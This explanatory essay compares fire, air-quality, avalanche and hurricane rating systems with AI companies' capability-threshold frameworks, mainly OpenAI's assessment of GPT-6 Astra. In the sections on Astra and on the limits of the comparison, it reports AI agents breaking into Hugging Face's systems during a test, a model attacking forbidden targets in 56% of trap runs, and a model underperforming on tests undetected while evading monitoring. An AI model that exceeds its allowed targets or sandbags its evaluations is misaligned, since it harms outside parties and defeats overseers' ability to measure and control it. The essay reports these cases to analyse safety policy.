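# What public hazard rating systems teach about AI capability thresholds

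## Hazard ratings and AI safety policies: what is being compared

A hazard rating system is a scale with a few named levels that a public body uses to announce how dangerous a condition is or soon will be. Governments run such systems for bushfires, tropical storms, avalanches, volcanoes and air pollution. Some only inform the public, while others have legal consequences. In Australia, for example, lighting a campfire on a day of total fire ban is an offence. Since September 2023, AI developers have adopted similarly structured policies for their own products. These frontier safety frameworks describe abilities that would make an AI model dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards the company needs once a model has those abilities.

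Fire managers have rated danger for more than a century, as Hollis, Matthews and Fox-Hughes note in *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*. The oldest AI framework is three years old. People who write or judge AI frameworks can therefore look to the older systems for evidence on problems that are new to them, such as where to draw the line between levels and whom to trust with the decision. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

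### Hazard, level and trigger

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a grassfire, a hurricane, or an AI model that can write working cyberattacks. Exposure is who or what the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them if it did. Risk is the chance and size of the resulting harm, and it depends on all three. A fierce fire in an empty desert is a severe hazard but a small risk, because there is little nearby for it to harm.

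An index is a number calculated from several measurements to represent how severe a hazard is. Levels are the few named steps of a scale, such as Extreme or Critical, and a threshold is the value or description at which one level ends and the next begins. A trigger is a rule that requires a stated action when a level is reached. AI developers tend to combine the threshold and the trigger in the term "capability threshold", which means a described ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

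### From forecast to fire ban

Australia has used the Australian Fire Danger Rating System (AFDRS) since September 2022, when it replaced ratings that the forester A.G. McArthur had devised in the 1950s and 1960s. The Bureau of Meteorology supplies the weather data. Hollis and colleagues explain that the research prototype behind the present system uses hourly forecasts for squares 1.5 kilometres across, covering the continent. Fire and land management agencies supply maps of the vegetation and its condition. For each square, the software applies one of eight models of fire spread, depending on the vegetation, such as eucalypt forest, grass or spinifex, and calculates how fast a fire would advance and how intensely its front would burn.

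The result is the Fire Behaviour Index, which starts at 0 and can exceed 100. AFAC's *Design*, a training page from the council of Australian and New Zealand fire services, describes it as a tool for professionals, who need finer detail than the public. The public sees one of four Fire Danger Ratings: Moderate, High, Extreme or Catastrophic. The rating appears on roadside signs, on the Bureau's website and in the news, with a short message about what to do. Fire authorities also use the rating to help decide whether to declare a total fire ban. Each day has its own forecast and rating.

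People use judgement in the first step, when they map the fuel, and in the last, when they decide on a ban. The steps in between are arithmetic, so two forecasters who enter the same weather and maps into the software get the same number.

### From test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a comparable sequence in the summer of 2026. The company's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. Earlier models had reached High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened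 targets given only a broad goal.

Before it was sure, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reported that the company's largest planned training run of its kind was on hold. Part of the reason was an incident not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

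OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, made the firm finding that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

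Under the framework, that finding required safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a test using attempts to trick the model into giving cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also restricted the most advanced cyber functions, at first to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

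Both sequences run from a measurement to a level to a compulsory action, though neither OpenAI nor the fire scientists draw the parallel. The AI sequence differs in two ways. First, it has no index. OpenAI weighed benchmark scores and expert trials against a written description to reach a verdict, and another panel with the same evidence might have reached a different one. Second, it includes a separate verdict on whether the safeguards are good enough, and Astra's release depended on that verdict. Reaching Critical set the conditions for release but did not forbid it. An Australian fire rating, by comparison, does not depend on how many fire engines are available.

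OpenAI's Critical threshold also depends on both a model's abilities and the vulnerability of other people's software, because it refers to "hardened" targets. If defenders repaired enough flaws, a model with unchanged abilities might no longer meet the threshold. The Fire Behaviour Index, by contrast, describes how a fire would burn, whatever lies in its path.

### The frameworks and their levels

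METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had promised one under commitments that began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counted capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The table gives the level names in six of them. Its last four rows follow METR's survey and carry the survey's date.

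| Developer | Framework | Names of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Separate capability thresholds, no ladder; "ASL-3" survives as the name of a set of protections |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment |
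| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, Medium, High, Critical |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, High, Critical |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Thresholds |

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are probably the best-known names in the field, but the company has dropped most of the scheme. Under the original policy, each ASL was a set of required protections, and more capable models called for higher levels. Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer specifies these tiers, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though the company promised to keep the ASL-3 protections it already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with new and far worse kinds, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and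 automated research. For each threshold, separate columns list what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The latest version in Anthropic's list (2026), last updated in May, is 3.3, which reworded the threshold for new weapons.

The shared vocabulary is misleading. "Critical" is the upper of two levels at OpenAI, the top of four at Microsoft, and part of the name of every threshold at Google DeepMind. "High" also varies. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High means meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic technical training, in making a known threat. Microsoft's High covers helping a person with a science education make a known weapon, but also helping an expert make a new one, and much of that second case falls under Critical at OpenAI. A "High" rating is therefore less comparable between these two companies than a fire danger rating is between two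 Australian states.

### What the law adds

Two US state laws and a European code now rely on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the AI news site TensorFeed, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the AI Act, but the Act binds them even if they don't sign. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

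None of this amounts to a public rating. The California statute and the European code require companies to have thresholds but let each company set its own. The best-known levels also appear in documents separate from those written to comply with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation that goes beyond them. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework too. In November 2026 its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this arrangement falls short, and called for legislation on risk assessment, auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development (Amodei, 2026).

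### Four limits on the comparison

Fires recur and people record them, so Australian researchers could compare decades of McArthur's ratings with house losses. Hollis and colleagues report that most losses came at elevated levels, but that the ratings were often a poor guide to how large the losses would be. Nobody can run that check on an AI framework, because no catastrophe of the kind it describes is on record. OpenAI's definition of a Critical capability nearly guarantees that no such record exists, since it refers to a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Smaller incidents do provide useful evidence about particular models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI recreated the test as a trap, without its usual cyber safeguards. Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But these results can't show how often a High or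 Critical rating turns out to be right.

A fire danger forecast of Extreme may persuade people not to light fires, but it does not change the wind. AI developers do respond to their own ratings, because a higher level adds expense and delay. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy, since the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so could bring very costly measures or even a pause. The models may come to respond as well, so evaluators have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming, a problem that does not arise in calibrating a wind gauge. Anthropic's policy considers the possibility that AI systems will increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught when researchers told it to evade monitoring,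 though in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

AI companies rate the hazards of their own products, whereas the Bureau of Meteorology has no commercial stake in the weather it rates. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Williams and Freund say of Anthropic's new reports that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Outsiders have begun to check some of these assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold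 for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company based that finding on models it expects to build, and that a day before the filing it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true, but they show how much discretion a company has over when, and on what evidence, to declare that a level has been reached.

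The last difference is how long the restrictions last. A fire ban is tolerable partly because it is short. A model that can break into hardened systems keeps that ability, so its safeguards have to hold for as long as anyone can use or steal it, which makes them a continuing burden. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and warns that the checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. OpenAI's requirements can also loosen while a model's capability stays the same, because the company reserves the right to adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The nearest thing to a fire ban so far is a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to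 improve safety*. Fire authorities lift a ban when the weather changes, but the end of Anthropic's pause depends on the company's own progress, because its stated purpose is to let its safety and security measures keep up with development.

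## How a fire danger index is calculated

A fire danger index converts weather readings, and usually an estimate of how dry the vegetation is, into a number that indicates how a fire would behave. Fire agencies use the number to declare fire bans and schedule planned burns (Sharples, McRae and colleagues, 2009, *A simple index for assessing fire danger rating*). For half a century, most of Australia used one formula for its forests, though Western Australia had a separate system. Australia now uses a different fire model for each broad type of vegetation. Canada calculates its index in stages, starting with the moisture in three layers of the forest floor, while the United States uses several indices.

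### McArthur's formula

McArthur issued his forest index as a circular slide rule, which a fire officer turned to match the day's readings. The equation came later. Noble, Bary and Gill (1980), in *McArthur's fire-danger meters expressed as equations*, fitted curves to the numbers on the slide rules, which let computers do the sum. In its standard form the Forest Fire Danger Index (FFDI) is:

FFDI = 2 exp(−0.45 + 0.987 ln D − 0.0345 H + 0.0338 T + 0.0234 V)

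T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius, H the relative humidity in per cent, V the wind speed in kilometres per hour and D the drought factor. "Exp" means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. Because the terms add up inside the exponent, their effects on the index multiply. An extra 5 km/h of wind raises the index by about 12%, whatever the other readings are. The index doubles with roughly 30 km/h more wind, 20 degrees more heat or a fall of 20 percentage points in humidity.

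The drought factor runs from 0 to 10 and represents how much of the fuel is dry enough to burn. Lucas explains in *Fire Climates of Australia* that it combines the long-term dryness of the soil with the most significant rainfall of the past 20 days. Forecasters commonly estimate soil dryness with the Keetch-Byram Drought Index, which is the number of millimetres of water the soil lacks, up to 203. The fire danger index is almost proportional to the drought factor, so halving the drought factor nearly halves the index.

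The formula does not include the amount of fuel. According to CSIRO's *Mk5 Forest Fire Danger Meter*, a page from Australia's national science agency, McArthur assumed a tall eucalypt forest on level or undulating ground, with 12.5 tonnes of fine fuel, such as leaves and twigs, per hectare. A forest that burned last summer therefore gets the same index as one that hasn't burned for thirty years, if the weather is the same.

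### The fires behind the formula

McArthur got his data by lighting fires and recording the weather, the moisture and quantity of the fuel, the flame height and the speed of the fire. He also subjectively assessed how hard each fire was to put out. His first forest tables, of 1958, drew on 89 experimental fires, according to Hollis and colleagues. The Museum of Fire's *From Slide Rule to Sign Post* says he lit more than 450 between 1956 and 1961, many of them in forests around Canberra. By 1967, when the meter came into operational use, it summarised over 800 experimental fires and wildfire observations.

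McArthur lit these fires in low to moderate fire weather because test fires in extreme weather would have been too dangerous, so the upper part of the scale is an extrapolation. He set the top of the scale using what was then Australia's worst fire disaster, Black Friday, 13 January 1939, when bushfires killed 71 people in Victoria. Sullivan (2004), in *Nature of Severe Fire Events*, gives McArthur's benchmark for an index of 100 as 45°C, 8% humidity and a wind of 36 km/h. With the drought factor at its maximum of 10, the equation gives 99.8 for those conditions. Hollis and colleagues describe a different worst case of 35°C, 10% humidity and a wind of 45 km/h. The equation gives only 82 for those conditions, even at maximum drought, so the figures probably belong to an earlier version of the scale.

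An index of 100 meant a fire so fast and hot that it would be virtually impossible to control. McArthur's scale stopped there, but the equation can produce higher values. Lucas estimates that the index at Canberra reached 111 on the day of the 2003 bushfires. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Remembering Black Saturday* says many forecasts were well over 100 for 7 February 2009, when the Black Saturday fires killed 173 people in Victoria. The government then added a rating, Catastrophic, for values above 100.

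The new threshold of 100 is in the range where the index is most sensitive to forecast errors. On a day with a drought factor of 10, humidity of 10% and a temperature of 40°C, everything in the brackets except the wind adds up to 2.83. A wind of 50 km/h adds 1.17, which makes 4.00, and twice e to the power of 4.00 is about 109. At 45 km/h the index is about 97, and at 25 km/h about 61. A 5 km/h error in the wind forecast can therefore put the day on the wrong side of 100. The same error on a mild day with an index of 20 would shift it by only two or three points. Hollis and colleagues cite a 1995 finding by the fire researchers Cheney and Gould that forecasts made with McArthur's system can be expected to vary by at least one rating category.

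Later researchers also questioned whether the mild experimental fires had shown how fast summer fires spread. McCaw, Gould and Cheney (2008), in *Existing fire behaviour models under-predict the rate of spread of summer fires*, reported that the models in use predicted slower spread than occurred in open jarrah forest, a eucalypt forest of Western Australia. New experiments could correct this error. CSIRO's *PyroPage* (2018) compared older spread models with their replacements and found smaller errors and less bias in the newer ones for almost every type of vegetation. However, McArthur's index could not use the better models because its structure was fixed.

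### Canada's three layers of moisture

The Canadian Fire Weather Index dates from 1970, and its present form from 1987. It uses a much more elaborate calculation than McArthur's index to estimate how dry the fuel is. Dowdy, Mills and colleagues (2009) set out the method in *Australian fire weather as represented by the McArthur Forest Fire Danger Index*. The calculation starts with the temperature, humidity and wind speed at noon, and the rainfall over the previous 24 hours.

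The system uses these readings to update three moisture codes, one for each layer of the forest floor. Each update starts from the code's value the day before, so past weather still affects it. The layers dry at very different speeds. A layer's time lag is the time it takes to lose about two-thirds of its excess moisture. Excess moisture is the amount above the level at which the layer would settle in steady weather. The last column of the table, calculated from the time lags, shows how much of that excess would be gone after two days of steady drying.

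| Moisture code | What it covers | Typical depth | Time lag | Excess lost in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Fuel Moisture Code | Litter and other fine fuel on the surface | 1.2 cm | 16 hours | 95% |
| Duff Moisture Code | Loose, decomposing matter | 7 cm | 12 days | 15% |
| Drought Code | Deep, compact organic matter | 18 cm | 52 days | 4% |

The next step combines the codes into two intermediate indices. The Initial Spread Index uses the wind and the moisture of the fine fuel to estimate how quickly a fire would spread. The Buildup Index uses the moisture of the two deeper layers to estimate how much of the heavier fuel could burn. The system then merges the two into the Fire Weather Index, which represents the day's peak fire intensity, the energy that each metre of the fire's front would give off per second. The intermediate indices remain useful because they indicate how a fire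 would burn. A windy day soon after a wet month may combine a high spread index with a low buildup index, which suggests a fast but shallow fire. In a long drought with little wind, the spread index is low and the buildup index is high, and fires burn slowly but deep into the ground.

Dowdy and colleagues calculated both national indices from eight years of Australian weather data. Both are most sensitive to wind, then to humidity, then to temperature. But the Canadian index is relatively more sensitive to wind and rain, and McArthur's to heat and dry air. The Canadian index doubles when wind speed rises by about 20 km/h, while McArthur's doubles with a rise of nearly 30 km/h. The two can therefore rank two bad days differently, although both use the same kinds of weather data.

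The Canadian formulas describe fire in a standard stand of jack pine, a North American tree, but New Zealand, Indonesia and Malaysia have also adopted the system. Countries that adopt it usually analyse their own historical fire weather to reset the boundaries between danger classes. The index can be used in different countries because it ranks days by dryness and wind, but what a given value means depends on the local vegetation and climate.

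### America's several indices

The US National Fire Danger Rating System, which NWCG's *Fire danger background* dates to 1964, doesn't reduce everything to one index. Automatic weather stations send in daily readings, and a central processor calculates several outputs. Those that the Texas A&M Forest Service (2000) lists include:

- the burning index, which reflects how long the flames would be and so how hard the fire would be to contain
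- the energy release component, which reflects how much heat the available fuel could give off
- the moisture of "1,000-hour" fuels, logs thick enough to take about six weeks to respond to a change in the weather
- a one-word rating for the public.

The guide *National Fire Danger Rating System* also describes an ignition component, a score from 1 to 100 for the chance that a burning ember will start a fire that needs firefighters.

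The burning index fluctuates with the wind and suits decisions about a single day, while the energy release component changes slowly and is better for following how a season develops. Local managers choose which index to use for the public rating and compare its value with their own area's weather history. About 90% of stations used the burning index and the rest used the energy release component, according to *Fire Potential / Fire Danger Maps*, a US Forest Service page archived in 2004. Two neighbouring districts can therefore post the same word on their signs based on different indices. The rating fits local conditions, but an outsider can't infer a physical quantity from the word.

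### Eight fire models and one scale

The AFDRS was instead designed to produce a number with the same practical meaning everywhere in Australia. McArthur's indices covered only forest and grass, so forecasters had to treat every other kind of vegetation as one or the other. Spinifex, for example, grows in separate clumps across a quarter of the continent, and fire has to jump the gaps between them, but the old system rated it as ordinary grassland.

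*Australian Fire Danger Rating System* (Kenny, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes the research prototype, which assigned each 1.5-kilometre square of the map the fuel type that covers most of it. The fuel type determines which of the eight models calculates the fire's speed from the wind, the fuel's moisture and some description of the fuel. For most fuel types, the software then multiplies that speed by the weight of fuel per square metre and the heat released per kilogram of fuel to get the fireline intensity, in kilowatts per metre of fire front.

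The *Australian Fire Danger Rating System Fire Behaviour Index Technical Guide* (Matthews and Holmes, 2023) gives the equations, so anyone can work through a case. This one uses the weather from the earlier example, 40°C and 10% humidity, and ungrazed, fully dried grass weighing 4 tonnes per hectare. The moisture formula gives the grass a water content of 2.8%, which the software raises to 5%, its minimum. The remaining steps give the following results for the same three wind speeds.

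| Wind | Speed of the fire | Fireline intensity | Fire Behaviour Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 6.9 km/h | 14,300 kW/m | 40 |
| 45 km/h | 11.8 km/h | 24,400 kW/m | 95 |
| 50 km/h | 13.0 km/h | 26,800 kW/m | 102 |

The last column comes from a conversion table. For grass, an intensity of 17,500 kilowatts per metre corresponds to an index of 50, and 25,000 to an index of 100. The software draws a straight line between such points and rounds down to a whole number. In this example, a 5 km/h error in the wind forecast is still enough to move the index across 100, where Catastrophic begins. Better physics has made the index more meaningful, but some days will always fall close to a threshold.

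Each fuel type has its own conversion table. An intensity of 20,000 kilowatts per metre gives an index of 75 in forest, 66 in grass and 50 in temperate shrubland. Hollis and colleagues explain that the designers placed the tables' fixed points where fire managers would change their strategy or where the likely consequences change. In spinifex and in buttongrass, a Tasmanian moorland plant, the table converts the fire's speed instead of its intensity. In mallee-heath, dry country with low eucalypts and shrubs, it also accounts for the chance that a fire would spread at all. The common index therefore contains a good deal of human judgement about what counts as equally serious in different landscapes. The designers made those judgements in advance and published them, and the software applies them the same way every day.

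The new system also relies on extrapolation. Its designers needed another fixed point above 100, and for most fuel types they set 200 at 90,000 kilowatts per metre, the intensity of the Kilmore East fire on Black Saturday. McArthur had used 1939 in much the same way. Some models also had no way to account for rain. The forest model assumes a dry summer, so the developers scaled down its fuel using the drought factor from McArthur's system. For shrubland and mallee-heath, they used a moisture formula developed for buttongrass. Matthews and Holmes write that some of these changes lacked "a proper scientific foundation", and they call for research to replace them. Kenny and colleagues add that rainforests, wetlands and suburbs have no fire models of their own, and that most of the models adapted for them had not been adequately tested. Even so, the prototype outperformed McArthur's system in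 a live trial in 2017–18.

### From grid squares to a district rating

The Bureau of Meteorology issues one public rating for each fire weather district, an area with broadly similar weather, rather than for each square. It therefore has to reduce thousands of values to one. Averaging them would hide a small area of dangerous forest in an otherwise mild district, while taking the highest would rate the whole district by a single unusual square.

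The system uses the 90th percentile instead. It sorts the index values of all the squares in a district from lowest to highest, then takes the value that at least 10% of them equal or exceed, according to AFAC's *An Explanation of Fire Weather District Ratings Calculations* (2025). Suppose a district has 1,000 squares, and the index is 120 in the forested hills and 40 everywhere else. If the hills cover 110 squares, the district's index is 120 and its rating is Catastrophic. If they cover 90, the index is 40 and the rating is only High, though the hills are just as dangerous. AFAC's *An Explanation of Fire Weather District Ratings Calculations* (2026) says the aim is to represent the areas of highest risk without following isolated extremes, and warns that conditions in some places can be worse than the rating indicates.

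Under this rule, a small area of dangerous fuel can determine a whole district's rating. Kenny and colleagues found that forest is the most common fuel in only 18% of districts but covers at least a tenth of the land in 38%, which is enough to determine the rating there. This suits a system meant to protect people, because Australia's forests are mostly near its big cities. The rule also means that moving a district boundary can change a place's rating even if its weather and vegetation stay the same.

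### What the calculation leaves out

A fire danger rating indicates how dangerous a fire could be "if one started", according to AFAC's *AFDRS Key Messages* (2025). The Fire Behaviour Index does not account for the likelihood of ignition, so a Catastrophic day without lightning, fallen power lines or careless campers can pass without a fire. Similarly, according to Sanabria's *Mapping of Australian Fire Weather Potential*, the conditions that weather-based indices describe lead to bushfires only where fuel and a source of ignition are also present.

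The index also ignores exposure, meaning what lies in a fire's path. Matthews and Holmes report that a measure called the power of fire, which totals a fire's intensity along its whole edge, matches past house losses much better than McArthur's index does. But it depends on the fire's size, which a forecaster can't know before the fire starts. In a 2015–16 trial in New South Wales, researchers tried to get around this by simulating a new fire every hour and letting each grow for a set time. Fast grass fires dominated the results, and the method did not become part of the AFDRS.

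McArthur designed his ratings around how hard a fire would be to suppress, and the new system's categories also reflect which firefighting tactics would work, but neither accounts for the crews and aircraft available on the day. AFAC began a new phase of the programme in December 2024 to fill some of these gaps, according to its *AFDRS background*. It is building separate indices for ignition, suppression and impact, so the Fire Behaviour Index will measure only the fire itself.

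The index also omits some of the physics. A fire moves about twice as fast up a 10-degree slope as on flat ground, but the AFDRS treats the whole country as flat because researchers have no accepted way to convert steepness into danger. Its models describe fires that have already reached full speed, so it may overrate the danger from a new fire. Sudden wind changes can turn the long side of a fire into its front, but the prototype covered them with a separate warning and did not adjust the rating. The designers chose to list such dangers beside the index when they could not calculate their effect on it.

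### No equation from an AI test score to harm

The AFDRS calculates fireline intensity from wind speed using relationships that people measured by burning real vegetation. The intermediate results are in physical units, so a researcher who doubts the link between wind and the speed of a grassfire can test it by burning more grass. The fire researchers do not compare their system with AI evaluation, but AI developers have no comparable chain of calculations. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, its evidence included a perfect score on a cyberattack test and the results of experts' trials. No known equation converts either into a number of break-ins or a cost in damage. A model that scores 80% on such a test is not known to be twice as dangerous as one that scores 40%. It may not be more dangerous at all if the extra tasks it solves are ones that real attackers seldom need.

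Fire indices, like AI tests, do not predict harm directly. They predict how a fire will behave, using measurements that link weather to fire behaviour. An AI test measures performance on chosen tasks, and evaluators have to judge for themselves what that performance would mean if an attacker used the model. Like McArthur, they have to test under safe conditions and draw conclusions about dangerous ones. He could extend a curve whose slope he had measured, but later experiments still showed that models from his era gave predictions that were too low for some summer fires. AI evaluators do not yet have a measured curve to extend from a contained test to an attack on the outside world.

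## Combining different dangers in one rating

The fire indices combine several measurements to rate one hazard, but other agencies have to rate several hazards at once. Polluted air contains various harmful substances, and a hurricane brings wind, rain and storm surge. An AI model may likewise be weak at biology but very good at breaking into computer systems. Air quality agencies in the United States report only the worst pollutant, European avalanche forecasters look up combinations of conditions in a table, and American hurricane forecasters rate only the wind. AI developers mostly assess each danger separately, so the worst one determines how a model is handled. In November 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed shared limits that would rest largely on a single measure.

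### Air quality: the worst pollutant sets the number

The US Air Quality Index runs from 0 to 500. It covers ozone, two size classes of airborne particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. For each pollutant, the Environmental Protection Agency publishes breakpoints, the concentrations at which one level gives way to the next. The index for a pollutant at concentration C is:

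I = (I_high − I_low) ÷ (B_high − B_low) × (C − B_low) + I_low

B_low and B_high are the breakpoints on either side of C, and I_low and I_high are the corresponding index values. The formula interpolates linearly between fixed points, as the Australian fire software does. The highest result becomes the index for the day.

Suppose a town's air averages 40.0 micrograms of fine particles (PM2.5) per cubic metre over 24 hours. Under the breakpoints the agency adopted in 2024, concentrations from 35.5 to 55.4 correspond to index values from 101 to 150, the level named Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups. The particle index is therefore 49 ÷ 19.9 × 4.5 + 101, or 112. The town's ozone averages 0.077 parts per million over eight hours. For ozone, the same level runs from 0.071 to 0.085, which gives an index of 122. The town reports the higher value, 122, and names ozone as the main pollutant.

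A second town has the same ozone but almost clean air otherwise, with 5.0 micrograms of particles. It also reports 122, although its residents are breathing much less pollution. Canada's Air Quality Health Index would separate the two, because it adds up the estimated extra risk of death from three pollutants:

AQHI = (1000 ÷ 10.4) × [(e^(0.000537 × ozone) − 1) + (e^(0.000871 × nitrogen dioxide) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

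The two gases are measured in parts per billion. The table assumes that both towns have 20 parts per billion of nitrogen dioxide and that all readings stay constant through the day.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| US index for ozone | 122 | 122 |
| US index for fine particles | 112 | 28 |
| US Air Quality Index | 122 | 122 |
| Canadian index | 8 (high risk) | 6 (moderate risk) |

One advantage of taking the maximum is that clean readings for five pollutants can't dilute a dangerous reading for the sixth. The public also learns which pollutant is the problem, and nobody has to work out how much ozone is as bad as a given amount of soot. Canada could add its three pollutants together only because epidemiologists had compared daily deaths with daily air readings in its cities, which let them express all three in one unit of harm. AI developers have no such records for biological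 and cyber dangers, which makes a sum hard to justify.

### Avalanches: a table of combinations

European avalanche services use five danger levels: Low, Moderate, Considerable, High and Very High. To choose a level for a region, forecasters first classify the stability of the snowpack, from very poor, where avalanches release by themselves or at the slightest load, to good. They then estimate whether many, some, few or almost no slopes have that stability. Finally, they judge how large the avalanches could be, from size 1, which is unlikely to bury anyone, to size 5, which can devastate a valley floor. A shared table, the EAWS matrix, gives a danger level for each combination of stability, frequency and size.

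The matrix accounts for how factors combine, which a maximum can't do. Ozone harms people whether or not there is soot in the air, so it makes sense to score the two separately. But the avalanche danger level has to depend on stability, frequency and size together. If the snow is stable everywhere, a slope that could in theory produce an enormous avalanche is not very dangerous, yet a rule that reported the worst of the three scores would rate it Very High.

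The matrix's developers set its values using the judgement of experienced forecasters, not an equation. Some cells contain a second level in brackets for cases where the first does not seem to fit. Forecasters can disagree about what to enter because they have to infer the stability of a whole mountain region from scattered observations. But the matrix narrows their disagreement to specific questions, such as whether weak slopes are "some" or "many".

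Combining the ingredients also hides information. A region with many unstable slopes and modest avalanches can get the same level as one with fewer unstable slopes and larger avalanches, although a skier would plan differently for each. Avalanche bulletins therefore give the level along with the type of problem and the altitudes and slope directions where it occurs. When a region has more than one avalanche problem, European forecasters use the matrix to rate each one and publish the highest level.

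### Hurricanes: the wind alone

Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, who directed the US National Hurricane Center, developed their five-category hurricane scale around 1970. For decades, the published table gave each category a range of wind speed, central air pressure and storm surge, which is the rise in sea level as a storm pushes water ashore. In 2010 the Hurricane Center removed pressure and surge from the table and renamed the scale the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale. A hurricane's category now depends only on its strongest sustained wind, with Category 1 starting at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157.

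The Center was right to take surge out of the table, because a storm's surge depends on its width, its speed and angle of approach, and the shape of the seabed. Hurricane Charley, a small Category 4 storm, raised a surge of 6 to 8 feet in Florida in 2004. Hurricane Ike was only a Category 2 when it reached Texas in 2008, but it was very wide, and its surge reached 15 to 20 feet. A table that listed surge by category would have overstated Charley's surge and understated Ike's.

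After the change, the scale accurately rated wind, a minor cause of hurricane deaths, but did not measure storm surge or rain. Edward Rappaport of the Hurricane Center reported in 2014 that water had caused about 90% of direct deaths from Atlantic tropical cyclones in the United States between 1963 and 2012. Storm surge caused about half of all the deaths, many of them in Hurricane Katrina, and flooding from rain caused about a quarter. Wind caused less than 10%. In the Center's figures for 2013 to 2022, the deadliest hazard had changed to rain flooding, which caused 57% of deaths, while surge caused 11%.

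Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues proposed the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale in 2021. It gives wind, surge and rain a category each, and the storm's overall category is normally the highest of the three. If at least two hazards share that highest category and it is 3 or above, the storm moves up one step. A storm with Category 3 surge and Category 3 rain would be a Category 4, even with weak winds. Two Category 5 hazards would make a Category 6, which other researchers have proposed for wind alone. The rule is still simple, and it counts some of the combined danger that the highest category alone leaves out. But the size of the increase is a convention, because nobody has measured whether two Category 3 hazards do as much damage as one Category 4.

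Other researchers have looked for a better single number. Philip Klotzbach and colleagues found in 2020 that central pressure, which the Center had dropped, predicted the damage from US hurricanes better than maximum wind did. Storms with low pressure tend to be wide and have strong winds, so pressure reflects some of the surge danger that wind speed does not.

### AI frameworks keep the dangers apart

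OpenAI applies its High and Critical thresholds separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for each danger separately. OpenAI used to publish an overall score too. When it released GPT-4o in 2024, it rated the model low for three kinds of danger, borderline medium for persuasion, and medium overall. The air quality rule of taking the highest rating would have given the same overall result.

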